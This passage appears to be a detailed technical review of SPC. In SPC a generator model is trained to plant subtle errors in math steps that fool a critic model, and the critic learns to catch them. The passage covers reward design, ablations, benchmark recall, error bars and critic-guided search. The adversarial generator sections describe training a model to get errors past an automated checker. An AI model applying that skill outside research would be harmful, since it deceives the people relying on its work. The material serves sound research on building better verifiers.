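The first factor, π(y|x) / π_old(y|x), is the importance ratio, which is needed because the examples come from the old model while the update applies to the current one. If the old model wrote a critique with probability 0.2 and the current model would write it with probability 0.3, the ratio is 1.5 and the example counts for more. All ratios start at 1. As training makes a bad critique less likely, its ratio shrinks and so do the updates against it, which keeps training from focusing on text the model no longer writes.

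The ratio can also become very large, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token in a 200-token critique becomes 1% more likely, the ratio rises to 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3. Many training methods, including the one Xiong and colleagues used, limit how much the ratio can affect the update. SPC's published rule has no such limit, so it depends on other restraints.

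The KL term is one limit on how far training moves the critic from the reference model. Suppose a program estimates it separately for each text as log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), a common method. If a critique becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as under the reference model, its advantage falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A good critique with an advantage of +1 stops gaining probability when the logarithm reaches 10, because the penalty then cancels the advantage. The whole critique is then about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, but for a critique of 200 tokens that is an average increase of only about 5% per token.

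Another is an imitation loss with a coefficient of 0.15. It is the same loss as in the initial training and makes chosen example texts more likely regardless of the ratio. Chen and colleagues add it for stability but don't specify which texts it covers. If it covers the texts that won, it roughly raises their advantages by 0.15 at the start of training. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the initial training to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

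### The rule in numbers

The generator's training data contains equal numbers of successes, valid steps that the critic caught, and rewrites that failed the completion test. Its average reward is therefore

(1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −1/3.

Subtracting this baseline gives a success an advantage of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 and a failure an advantage of −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. The critic's data contains equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so its baseline is 0.

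| Example | Share of that player's data | Reward | Baseline | Advantage before the KL term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator: valid step, critic misses it | 1/3 | +1 | −1/3 | +4/3 |
| Generator: valid step, critic catches it | 1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| Generator: rewrite fails the completion test | 1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| Critic: right verdict | 1/2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Critic: wrong verdict | 1/2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

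This assumes a separate baseline for each role. Chen and colleagues define the baseline as the average reward of all samples, which could also mean both players' samples together. In the first round, the baseline would then be −2,000/12,400, or about −0.16, and the critic's advantages would be +1.16 and −0.84. Separate baselines are more likely, because the released code trains the critic with its own script on its own data file. They also make more sense in a game whose sides have unequal chances. *GameSmith* (2026) describes self-play in which one model plays both sides of many games, and it also gives each side its own baseline, equal to that side's expected result.

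In textbook reinforcement learning, a baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the output being judged. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the model's own outputs is zero, and multiplying it by any constant b still gives zero. The baseline serves only to make the updates less noisy.

SPC departs from this because the team selects its examples by their results. At the first generator's rates, 21.5% of rewrites defeat the solver and 20.6% of those get past the critic, so about 4.4% of all rewrites succeed, compared with a third of those in the training data. The importance ratio doesn't correct for this selection, since it compares only the old and current models. With this selection, the baseline affects the direction of the update as well as the noise. Without the baseline, the generator would train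 on two rewrites it learns to make less likely for every one it learns to make more likely.

Selecting equal thirds helps the generator learn more about what makes an error easy to catch. With the natural proportions, the baseline would be about −0.91, so a success would have an advantage of +1.91 and a failure one of −0.09. Rewrites that don't defeat the solver are so common that they would account for over 80% of the total negative advantage. With equal thirds, half of it comes from errors that the critic caught.

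### Training the generator without failed rewrites

To test what the rewrites that fail the completion test contribute, Chen and colleagues trained a generator without them. It learned only from valid sneaky steps, with those the critic missed as positive examples and those it caught as negative examples.

| Generator | Rewrites that defeat the solver | Win rate against the initial critic | Win rate against the critic after one round |
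| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-play | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| After one round, all three kinds of example | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| After one round, without failed rewrites | 12.1% | 19.6% | 8.7% |

Training the generator without failed rewrites left it worse than before self-play. The share of all rewrites that defeat both the solver and the initial critic (the product of the first two columns) was 4.4% before self-play, 8.3% after training on the full data and 2.4% after training without failed rewrites.

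The drop against the solver is easy to explain. Errors that the critic misses probably tend to be small changes to the original step, and a generator that learns to make ever smaller changes will often produce a harmless step. Nothing in the reduced data discourages that. It is less clear why the generator also failed to get better at fooling the critic, the one thing its rewards still encouraged. One possible reason is that the reduced dataset was smaller, but Chen and colleagues don't give its size.

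The researchers conclude that the generator needs rewards from both the solver and the critic. Their experiment supports the need for the solver's reward. But they report no generator trained on the solver's results alone, so it remains unknown how much the adversarial part of the reward adds beyond training the generator to write harmful errors.

### Pairing critiques of the same step

The other experiment tests the effect of pairing the critic's training examples. The critic writes four critiques of each valid sneaky step, and they don't always agree. In the divisors problem, two critiques might notice that 3 × 2 leaves out the exponent 0, while the other two accept the step. Chen and colleagues then pair a critique that reached the right verdict with one that didn't, so that the two examples have the same input and opposite rewards. After one round of training, the critic's score on ProcessBench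 rose from 70.8% to 76.8% with pairing and to 75.0% without it.

Pairing plausibly helps because it removes differences in difficulty. With unpaired data, many of the good critiques concern easy steps and many of the bad ones concern hard steps, so the critic may learn from features of the steps themselves, such as topic or length. Within a pair the step is the same, so only the critiques can explain the difference in reward. The average reward for each step is also 0, so the single baseline for the whole dataset suits every step.

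It also concentrates training on steps about which the critic is undecided. If the critic catches a given error with probability r, the chance that four critiques include both verdicts is

1 − r⁴ − (1 − r)⁴.

The chance of producing a pair is 88% for r = 0.5, 34% for r = 0.9 and 4% for r = 0.99. Steps that the critic nearly always gets right rarely produce a pair, which does little harm. But the formula is symmetric, so an error that the critic catches only 1% of the time also produces a pair just 4% of the time. Pairing therefore gives the critic little practice on the errors it misses most often. Xiong and colleagues had a related problem when their 7B judge began giving the same verdict in all four attempts. Their method learns only from differences between attempts, so progress stopped after about 200 training steps until they changed the settings to keep the verdicts more varied.

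The measured advantage of 1.8 points is fairly small. The test uses 3,400 steps from ProcessBench, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the sampling of steps. Because both critics judged the same steps, the comparison is somewhat more reliable than if they had judged different steps, but Chen and colleagues report only one training run of each kind.

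## How detection accuracy changed over the rounds

Chen and colleagues ran two rounds of the game. In round 1, the initial generator played the initial critic, which gave the critic 6,400 critiques to learn from. Training on the results produced a round-1 generator and a round-1 critic.

The team next set the round-1 generator against the initial critic, rather than the round-1 critic, and collected another 6,800 critiques. They then merged the data from both rounds and trained the initial generator and the initial critic again, each on its share of the data.

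| Model | Starts from | Learns from games between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round-1 critic | Initial critic | Initial generator and initial critic (6,400 critiques) |
| Round-2 critic | Initial critic | The same games, plus round-1 generator and initial critic (13,200 critiques in all) |
| Round-1 generator | Initial generator | Initial generator and initial critic (6,000 rewrites) |
| Round-2 generator | Initial generator | The same games, plus round-1 generator and initial critic (12,000 rewrites in all) |

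The round-2 critic was therefore trained on about twice the data from the same starting point as the round-1 critic, rather than from the round-1 critic itself. The initial critic wrote every critique in that data, so the generator never faced an improved critic.

### Why the initial critic played again

The team first matched the round-1 generator against the round-1 critic, and the generator won only 13.2% of the time. A critic trained on data from this match and the round-1 data scored 72.0% on ProcessBench, compared with 76.8% for the round-1 critic. The generator's match against the initial critic was more even, with the generator winning 32.5% of the time, and adding data from that match raised the score to 77.7%. The published version also reports a drop, from 75.0% after one round to 71.6% after two, when Chen and colleagues used neither the more even match nor paired critiques.

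They suggest that the critic learns little from a lopsided game, much as a chess player learns little from weak opponents, and they mention overfitting as a possible cause. A sneaky step yields a training pair only if the critic's four verdicts on it are not all the same. If every error were equally hard to catch, a win rate of 32.5% would give a pair for 78% of the steps, and a win rate of 13.2% for 43%. The real figures are lower, because some errors are much harder to catch than others. An uneven match therefore wastes more rewrites, but that should only slow the critic's progress. It doesn't explain why adding the new data left the critic almost five points worse than the round-1 data alone.

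Wrong labels are one possible explanation. Some rewrites that pass the completion test are probably true but misleading, and a good critic should keep accepting them. As it catches more real errors, these correct steps make up a growing share of its supposed mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that 3% of the valid sneaky steps are in fact correct and that both critics accept 80% of those. That is 2.4 steps in every 100, which would be 7% of the initial critic's misses but 18% of the round-1 critic's. Training on the round-1 critic's misses would therefore push harder toward rejecting correct steps. It would help to know the recall on correct steps of the critic that scored 72.0%, but that figure is unpublished.

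The change of opponent also changed which model wrote the critiques. In the uneven match, the round-1 critic wrote the new critiques, while the initial critic had written the old ones. The team doesn't specify which of the two it then trained in this failed attempt, but either way a large part of the data came from a different model. SPC's learning rule weights each text by an importance ratio, which can become extreme when the model that wrote the text isn't the one being trained. This may explain the failure. In the even match, the initial critic wrote all the critiques and then trained on them, which avoided the problem. However, the round-2 generator learned from rewrites by two different generators and still improved, which is evidence against this explanation.

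The choice of match mattered a great deal in this experiment, but balance was only one of several differences between the matches. Other self-play research supports the general idea that difficulty needs controlling. *SPADE* (2026), which describes self-play in automatically generated environments, cites an earlier finding that naive self-play made reasoning models worse unless the researchers controlled task difficulty.

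*Hallucination Self-Play* builds difficulty into the generator's reward. The generator plants claims that a document doesn't support, and a detector judges each claim ten times. The reward is the share of those judgments that miss the claim, or zero if all ten miss it, so it is highest for claims that are hard but still possible to catch. In APRM, the method described in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, the judge trains on errors from past generators as well as the current one so that it can still catch the older kinds. SPC pairs a newer generator with an older critic, which is a cruder way to keep the two evenly matched but needs no extra mechanism.

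### The generator's progress

The table shows how all three generators did against the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solver and two of the critics. The last column is the product of the first two rates.

| Generator | Rewrites that defeat the solver | Win rate against the initial critic | Win rate against the round-1 critic | Rewrites that defeat the solver and the initial critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
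| Initial | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Round 1 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Round 2 | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

The generator got better at ruining solutions in both rounds. Its win rate against the initial critic rose overall from 20.6% to 30.3%, but all of that rise came in round 1. The small drop in round 2 may be noise, since Chen and colleagues don't report how many steps the rates are based on.

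Two rounds of training raised the generator's win rate against the round-1 critic by only 2.7 points. The generator had trained only against the initial critic, so it learned to exploit that critic's weaknesses, and most of what it learned was of little use against a stronger one. No win rates against the round-2 critic are available, so it is unclear how evenly matched the generator and critic would have been in a third round.

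A win rate also covers only wrong steps, so a critic can lower it by rejecting more steps of every kind, without getting better at telling right from wrong. On PRM800K, the round-1 critic did become much more likely to reject steps, so the 13.2% may overstate its advantage over the generator.

### Three benchmarks as single-step tests

The win rates measure success only on planted errors, so the team also tested the critic on natural ones, using three sets of model-written solutions in which people had marked the errors. They cut each solution off after a particular step and asked the critic about that step. Half of the tested steps were correct and half were wrong. A critic that guesses, or that gives the same verdict every time, has an average recall of 50%.

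The usual ProcessBench task is to find the first error in a whole solution. Chen and colleagues instead used 3,400 individual steps, taking the first wrong step from each flawed solution and one random step from each correct solution. Their scores therefore aren't comparable with the usual ones. For example, the process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scores 56.5 on the usual task and 69.7 on this one.

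Chen and colleagues report that this test used 1,700 wrong steps from flawed solutions and 1,700 correct steps from correct solutions, but the experts who labelled ProcessBench found errors in 2,221 of the solutions and none in the other 1,179. The final answers do split evenly, with 1,700 right and 1,700 wrong, so the team may have sorted the solutions by final answer. In that case, 521 of the supposedly correct solutions contain an error, and some of the "correct" steps may be wrong. Alternatively, the team may have taken correct steps from before the error in flawed solutions. The test files are public, so anyone could check.

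The team took 1,341 pairs from the PRM800K test set, each with a correct and a wrong continuation of the same partial solution. This is in one way the cleanest of the three tests, because the problem and the partial solution can't help the critic tell which step is wrong. In ProcessBench, correct steps come from good solutions and wrong steps from bad ones, so a critic can do better just by noticing that a problem is hard or that a solution is going badly. That may be one reason Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model SPC starts from, has an average recall of 62.8% on ProcessBench but only 52.8% on PRM800K.

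DeltaBench contains long solutions by reasoning models. Its annotators marked every error, not only the first, so a wrong step can follow earlier wrong steps. The SPC team kept the mathematics problems and added as many correct steps as there were wrong ones, for a total of 1,542 steps. SPC is trained only on short solutions by ordinary chat models, so DeltaBench is the hardest test of whether it generalizes to other solvers.

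SPC probably trained on most of the MATH problems in ProcessBench, though with different solutions. Those problems come from the MATH test set, and PRM800K's training solutions cover 12,000 of the roughly 12,500 problems in MATH as a whole. This overlap probably explains little of the improvement on ProcessBench, because over both rounds the score rose not only by 6.7 points on MATH but also by 8.7 on OlympiadBench and 6.0 on Omni-MATH, whose problems come from other collections.

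### Average recall by round

The table gives the average recall on each test. The first three rows show SPC, and the rest show models that Chen and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Model | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPC, initial critic | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| SPC, round-1 critic | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| SPC, round-2 critic | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
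| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 69.3 | 59.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| Process reward model trained on PRM800K | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |
| Process reward model from *Math-Shepherd* | 62.1 | 50.0 | 53.3 |

The round-2 critic has the highest average on all three tests. The most interesting comparison is with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which drafted the critiques used to train the initial critic. On ProcessBench, the initial critic scored 4.4 points below that model but 2.5 points above it after self-play. The critic also writes much shorter critiques. However, the comparison models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results give little indication of how SPC would compare with a current model.

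Round 1 helped more on harder problems. It raised the score by 4.0 points on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, by 6.2 on MATH, and by about 7 on both OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Scores remain lowest on Omni-MATH, where the round-2 critic gets 69.2%. Some of the critic's apparent mistakes there may be errors in the labels. Zheng and colleagues found that the first three experts agreed on where the error was in only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept.

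Chen and colleagues give one example of the critic improving. A step wrongly claims that two equivalent expressions don't match. The initial critic accepted the step, but the round-2 critic identified the expressions as equivalent and rejected the step as a logical error.

### Fewer false alarms

Chen and colleagues report recall separately for correct and wrong steps on PRM800K and DeltaBench, but not on ProcessBench. The separate figures can show changes that an average can hide.

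| Model | PRM800K, correct steps | PRM800K, wrong steps | DeltaBench, correct steps | DeltaBench, wrong steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.1 | 81.6 | 21.8 | 74.7 |
| SPC, initial critic | 67.8 | 74.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| SPC, round-1 critic | 59.4 | 86.1 | 68.4 | 49.3 |
| SPC, round-2 critic | 74.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 52.8 |
| Process reward model trained on PRM800K | 74.4 | 72.8 | 90.1 | 26.8 |

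On DeltaBench, self-play made the critic worse at catching errors. It caught 64.0% of the wrong steps before self-play and 52.8% after two rounds. The average of its recall on correct and wrong steps rose only because it rejected fewer correct steps, 31.8% instead of 54.1%. On PRM800K, recall rose by 7.0 points for correct steps and 2.7 points for wrong ones, so about three quarters of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

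This is a real improvement, because SPC's critic gained more on correct steps than it lost on wrong ones. A critic that merely became more lenient would lose as much as it gained, and its average would stay about the same. False alarms matter a great deal in practice because most steps are correct. Suppose a solver writes 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong, and the critic has the recalls from DeltaBench. The initial critic would catch 32 of the errors and raise 514 false alarms, while the round-2 critic would catch 26 and raise 302. Only 8% of the round-2 critic's rejections would be justified, up from 6% for the initial critic.

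This result is odd, though, because the sneaky generator is meant to teach the critic to catch errors it would otherwise miss, and on long solutions by reasoning models the critic now misses more of them. It got better at accepting correct steps, but it could have learned that from the correct steps in its training data, which don't come from the generator. Learning to recognise planted errors may also have helped, by making the critic less likely to mistake a correct step for an error. The published results can't separate the two effects.

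In round 1, the share of all steps that the critic rejected rose from 53% to 63% on PRM800K but fell from 59% to 40% on DeltaBench. A general shift toward leniency or severity can't explain both changes, so the critic must respond differently to the two styles of solution. It is unclear why round 1 moved the two rates in opposite directions. In round 2, the rate fell to 51% on PRM800K, close to the true share of wrong steps, and barely changed on DeltaBench.

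The balance between the two kinds of mistake also matters for the comparison with process reward models, because it depends on the cutoff score chosen, below which a step counts as wrong. The very uneven recalls of the model trained on PRM800K suggest that its cutoff was far too lenient for DeltaBench's solutions. Chen and colleagues report no results with other cutoffs.

A standard assumption in signal detection theory is that the scores of correct steps and those of wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width. Under this assumption, the two recalls determine how far apart the curves are, and the best cutoff lies halfway between them. As a rough estimate, the process reward model's average recall at that cutoff would be about 63%, slightly above the round-2 critic's 60.5%. The estimate is fragile, because the same calculation gives an implausible-looking 66% for the *Math-Shepherd*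 model, which rejects nearly every step. But it casts doubt on SPC's lead on DeltaBench, since a better cutoff might erase it.

### Which differences exceed sampling error

Chen and colleagues give no error bars for these results. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary with a different choice of test steps, is easy to estimate. For a share p of N steps, it is

√(p(1 − p) / N).

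This gives about 0.8 points for the average recall on PRM800K and 1.2 points on DeltaBench. For ProcessBench it is about 0.75 points. That is slightly more than the formula gives for 3,400 steps, because the published score is an unweighted average of four subsets, so the smallest, GSM8K, counts as much as the others.

Comparing two critics requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. Part of the error cancels out because both critics judge the same steps, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question. Without the individual verdicts this requires, the standard error of a single score can serve as an estimate. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. By the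 usual standard, a difference should be about twice its standard error to be taken seriously.

| Test | Needed for significance (approximate) | Initial critic to round 1 | Round 1 to round 2 | Both rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProcessBench | 1.5 | +6.0 | +0.9 | +6.9 |
| PRM800K | 1.6 | +1.8 | +3.0 | +4.8 |
| DeltaBench | 2.4 | +3.9 | +1.7 | +5.6 |

The combined gain over both rounds is well outside sampling error on every test. The round-1 gains on ProcessBench and DeltaBench and the round-2 gain on PRM800K are also well outside sampling error. The round-1 gain on PRM800K is borderline.

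The 0.9-point gain on ProcessBench in round 2 could easily be chance. If one critic is right and the other wrong on a share d of the N steps, the standard error of the gain is about √(d/N). The gain would be two standard errors only if d were at most about 7%, but the changes in recall between the same two critics on PRM800K imply that they differ on at least 12% of the steps there. The changes on the four subsets of ProcessBench don't form a clear pattern either. The score rose by 2.2 points on GSM8K, 0.5 on MATH and 1.7 on OlympiadBench, and fell by 1.1 on Omni-MATH. The round-2 gain on DeltaBench is also too small to rely on.

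Gaps of this size are often not statistically significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models on the multiple-choice test MMLU and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than these estimates. DeltaBench includes several wrong steps from some solutions, and many of the PRM800K pairs must share a problem, since only 500 problems were held out for testing. Steps from the same solution or problem tend to be easy or hard together, so they give less information than the same number of unrelated steps. Each critic was also trained only once, so chance variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty.

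A smaller concern is that the team compared its training strategies on the same ProcessBench steps it used to report the final result. Choosing the best of several versions on a test makes the winner look slightly better than it is. This can't explain a gain of 6.9 points, but it is another reason to discount a gain of 0.9.

SPC's 2.5-point lead over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on ProcessBench is probably real. Its 2.2-point lead on PRM800K over the process reward model trained on that dataset is also likely real, but less certain. Its 2.0-point lead over the same model on DeltaBench is within the error, even before any change of cutoff. The errors cancel less for models this different than Wang's shortcut assumes.

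### The missing controls

The round-1 critic learned only from games against the initial generator, which had not yet adapted. Its entire gain therefore came from reinforcement learning on a fixed opponent's errors. On ProcessBench, this gain was 6.0 of the total 6.9 points. An adapting generator can have contributed at most the gains of round 2, which were 0.9 points on ProcessBench, 3.0 on PRM800K and 1.7 on DeltaBench.

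The round-2 critic had twice as much data, which could also explain even those gains. Chen and colleagues don't report the natural control, which would be to let the initial generator play the initial critic for longer, collect 13,200 critiques, and train a critic on those. If that critic did as well as the round-2 critic, the generator's training would have contributed nothing.

*Hallucination Self-Play* reports this control on its own task. Its detector, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 82.5 on a collection of 11 fact-checking tests before self-play. With a generator that kept adapting, the score rose to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. With a frozen generator and the same total amount of training, the score rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6.

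That is the best evidence that adaptation matters, and it fits SPC's results in one respect, since a fixed generator was nearly as good as an adapting one in the first round. But the collapse in the second round is so large that it looks more like a training failure than a lack of useful practice. The detector continued training from where it had stopped, on more output from the same generator, whereas SPC restarts from the initial critic each time. The frozen generator was also only a prompted base model, while SPC's initial generator had already been trained on 13,000 examples. For both reasons, a fixed generator might do less harm in SPC.

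Experiments on debate by the research group Arcadia Alignment suggest otherwise. One model proposed solutions, a second criticised them, and a weaker judge decided who was right. As a substitute for training that needs less compute, the researchers strengthened a model by sampling many of its answers and keeping those that the judge scored best for its side. Strengthening the proposer against a fixed critic made its solutions about as accurate as strengthening both models did, within the margin of error. This is weak evidence about SPC, because the main experiments used only 28 questions and measured the proposer's accuracy, not the critic's. The researchers consider it an open question whether a stronger critic helps.

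A further control would use no planted errors. The initial critic learned from PRM800K only by imitating critiques. Chen and colleagues could have applied reinforcement learning to the same human-labelled steps, rewarding the critic for agreeing with the labels. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the planted errors from that of switching from imitation to reinforcement learning. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, reinforcement learning on human labels alone raised a 7B detector's score on another test from 67.4 to 70.1, and the score after the first round of self-play was 72.9. If SPC is similar, it could have made a good part of its round-1 gain without a sneaky generator.

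What happens after round 2 is also unknown. On ProcessBench the gains shrink quickly, but on PRM800K round 2 helped more than round 1, so the two rounds show no consistent trend. The 7B detector in *Hallucination Self-Play* scored 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3 over three rounds, which suggests slow and diminishing progress. Further rounds of SPC would also require choosing an opponent for the generator. The initial critic would still be a balanced opponent for the round-2 generator, which fools it 30.3% of the time, but the errors that fool it are no longer good predictors of those that fool a better critic.

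The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. No one seems to have independently replicated its results. Later papers such as *SPADE* cite SPC as related work without rerunning it. A partial check would be easy, because Chen and colleagues have released the critic's training data, the three test files, and both the initial and the round-2 critic. Anyone could run the two critics on the same steps, with several critiques per step to reduce noise, to see how the gain on ProcessBench divides between correct and wrong steps. The round-1 critic wasn't released, so checking the gain from round 2 would require retraining that critic.

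## Guiding a solver's search with the critic

A critic that judges one step at a time can help a solver before the solution is finished. Chen and colleagues have the solver stop at each blank line, after writing a single step, so the critic can judge it. If the verdict is "correct", the solver adds the step to the partial solution and continues. If it is "incorrect", the solver discards the step and writes another from the same point. After five attempts, the search skips past the step.

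A solver's output is partly random, so a second attempt can differ from the first. In the divisors problem, the solver might first write that 72 has 3 × 2 = 6 divisors, then get (3 + 1)(2 + 1) = 12 on the next attempt. Chen and colleagues don't mention showing the solver the critique, so any improvement on a retry is probably due to chance. They also don't specify whether skipping means keeping the last rejected attempt or continuing without it.

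A solver can run the search several times on the same problem and choose the most common final answer. Without a critic, this kind of voting is called self-consistency.

Process reward models are usually applied only after the solver has finished several solutions, and their scores are then used to pick one solution or weight the votes. Chen and colleagues object that everything a solver writes after its first error is wasted, and that scores for those later steps are unreliable. Scoring finished solutions also can't help if none of them is right. But the retry search never goes back, so once the critic accepts a wrong step, the solver has to build on it. A model that scores the finished solution can still detect that something later went wrong.

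### What a critic can add

Suppose a new step is right with probability p, and the critic has recall c on correct steps and e on wrong ones. The critic accepts a right step with probability pc in all, and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(1 − e). An accepted step is therefore right with probability

pc / (pc + (1 − p)(1 − e)).

With p = 0.9 and the round-2 critic's recalls on PRM800K (c = 0.748 and e = 0.769), the formula gives 0.673 / (0.673 + 0.023), or 96.7%, so the error rate per step falls from 10% to about 3.3%. The chance of getting every step right in a ten-step solution rises from 35% to 71%.

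The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. The critic multiplies the odds that a step is right by c / (1 − e), which is 3.2 here, so odds of 9 to 1 become about 29 to 1. A critic that guesses has c = 1 − e, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same expression for whole solutions and calls it a precision ceiling because more attempts can't raise it. They only make the critic more likely to accept at least one. With the numbers above, the critic accepts 70% of attempts and rejects five in a row only 0.3% of the time, so a sixth attempt would add almost nothing.

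The table applies the formula to three pairs of recalls, always with p = 0.9. It leaves out the few steps that the search skips.

| Critic, and the test its recalls come from | Error per accepted step | Ten steps all right | Attempts per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | 10% | 35% | 1 |
| Round-2 critic, PRM800K | 3.3% | 71% | 1.4 |
| Round-1 critic, PRM800K | 2.5% | 77% | 1.8 |
| Round-2 critic, DeltaBench | 7.1% | 48% | 1.5 |

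By this calculation, the round-1 critic should guide a search on PRM800K-style solutions better than the round-2 critic, even though its average recall is three points lower. It misses fewer errors, and its extra false alarms only lead to more attempts. Average recall is therefore an imperfect measure of a critic's usefulness in a search. On the long solutions in DeltaBench, the round-2 critic misses nearly half the errors, so the expected benefit is much smaller.

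Even with the PRM800K recalls, 75% of the steps that the round-2 critic rejects are correct. Most retries replace a correct step with another correct step, which wastes effort but does little harm.

### Why real gains are smaller

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but a solver that misunderstands something tends to misunderstand it again. For whole solutions, Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

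The same thing can happen with steps. As an invented example, suppose the solver gets nine steps of a solution right 99% of the time each and the tenth only 9% of the time, so the average is still 90%. Without a critic, the whole solution is right 8% of the time. If the solver gets five attempts per step and keeps the last one when the critic rejects all five, a critic with the round-2 critic's PRM800K recalls raises this to about 20%, still far below 71%.

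Acceptance after many attempts is also weak evidence that a step is right. In the same example, a step that the critic accepts at the first attempt is right 97% of the time, but one that it accepts only at the fifth is right 45% of the time, since the solver seldom needs five attempts at an easy step. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming, where unit tests decided which attempts to accept. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and the tests accepted more wrong programs for them. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute used.

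The formula also assumes that the critic is equally reliable on every step. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that language models recognise correct solutions less well as problems get harder, so false alarms are probably most common on hard steps, where correct attempts are rare and valuable. How well the models caught wrong solutions did not vary predictably with difficulty, but stronger solvers' errors were harder to detect. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH500, a set of 500 held-out MATH problems, and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

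A step can also be correct but useless. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a sequence in which each term is twice the previous one plus one. A search that kept the steps with the highest correctness scores correctly computed terms up to the twenty-first but never reached the argument the problem needed. SPC's search is less prone to this because it takes the first step that passes instead of looking for the highest-scoring one, but its critic judges correctness, so it should also accept such steps.

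Fadeeva and colleagues' own method resembles SPC's search with voting. The solver proposes up to five versions of each step, and the method runs five searches and takes a vote. It accepts a proposal with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the solution so far is likely to end in the right answer. At the mildest setting, all five proposals were rejected on 11% of steps in MATH solutions and 44% in OlympiadBench solutions. At a stricter setting that gave better results, the figures were 20% and 81%. These rates depend heavily on the acceptance rule, so we can infer little from them about how often SPC runs out of attempts, which Chen and colleagues don't report. But they suggest that a limit of five can matter far more on hard problems than the formula's 0.3% implies.

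### Results on MATH500

Chen and colleagues tried the search with three solvers. All methods that involve voting use five solutions. "PRM" is the stronger of the two process reward models they tested, the one trained on PRM800K.

| Percentage solved, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver alone | 47.0 | 78.0 | 87.7 |
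| SPC alone | 54.5 | 83.0 | 92.3 |
| PRM alone | 54.6 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| Voting alone | 55.6 | 82.0 | 92.2 |
| Voting and PRM | 60.4 | 84.6 | 91.8 |
| Voting and SPC | 62.8 | 85.2 | 94.0 |

The critic alone raised the three solvers' scores by 7.5, 5.0 and 4.6 points, about as much as voting among five solutions did without a critic. Using both worked better than using either alone. For Llama, the combined gain was nearly the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that the critic and the vote fix different mistakes. The gains overlapped more for the stronger solvers.

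The search improved Llama and the 32B Qwen model by less than the formula predicts. The comparison assumes that a final answer is right exactly when every step is right, and that solutions have ten steps. Llama's 47.0% then corresponds to a success rate of about 93% per step, and a critic with the PRM800K recalls should raise the score to about 79%. It rose to 54.5%. The Qwen model reached 83.0%, compared with a predicted 93%. The search therefore delivered about a quarter of the predicted gain for Llama and a third for Qwen. The distilled R1 model scored 92.3%, slightly above the roughly 91% that the formula predicts with the DeltaBench recalls, which fit its long solutions better.

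The assumption behind this comparison is crude, because wrong steps can lead to right answers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic marking of final answers with marking by hand. The gap between them persisted however many solutions or steps the search tried, and it was wider on harder tests. A higher score on MATH500 is therefore only indirect evidence that the critic made the reasoning sounder.

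With 500 problems, the standard error of a score is about 2.2 points near 60%, 1.6 near 85% and 1.1 near 94%. Voting with SPC beats voting alone by 7.2 points for Llama, which is clearly a real difference. The 3.2-point gain for Qwen is borderline, and the 1.8-point gain for the distilled model could be chance. Voting with SPC beats voting with the process reward model by 2.4, 0.6 and 2.2 points for the same three models in order, and only the gain for the distilled model approaches significance.

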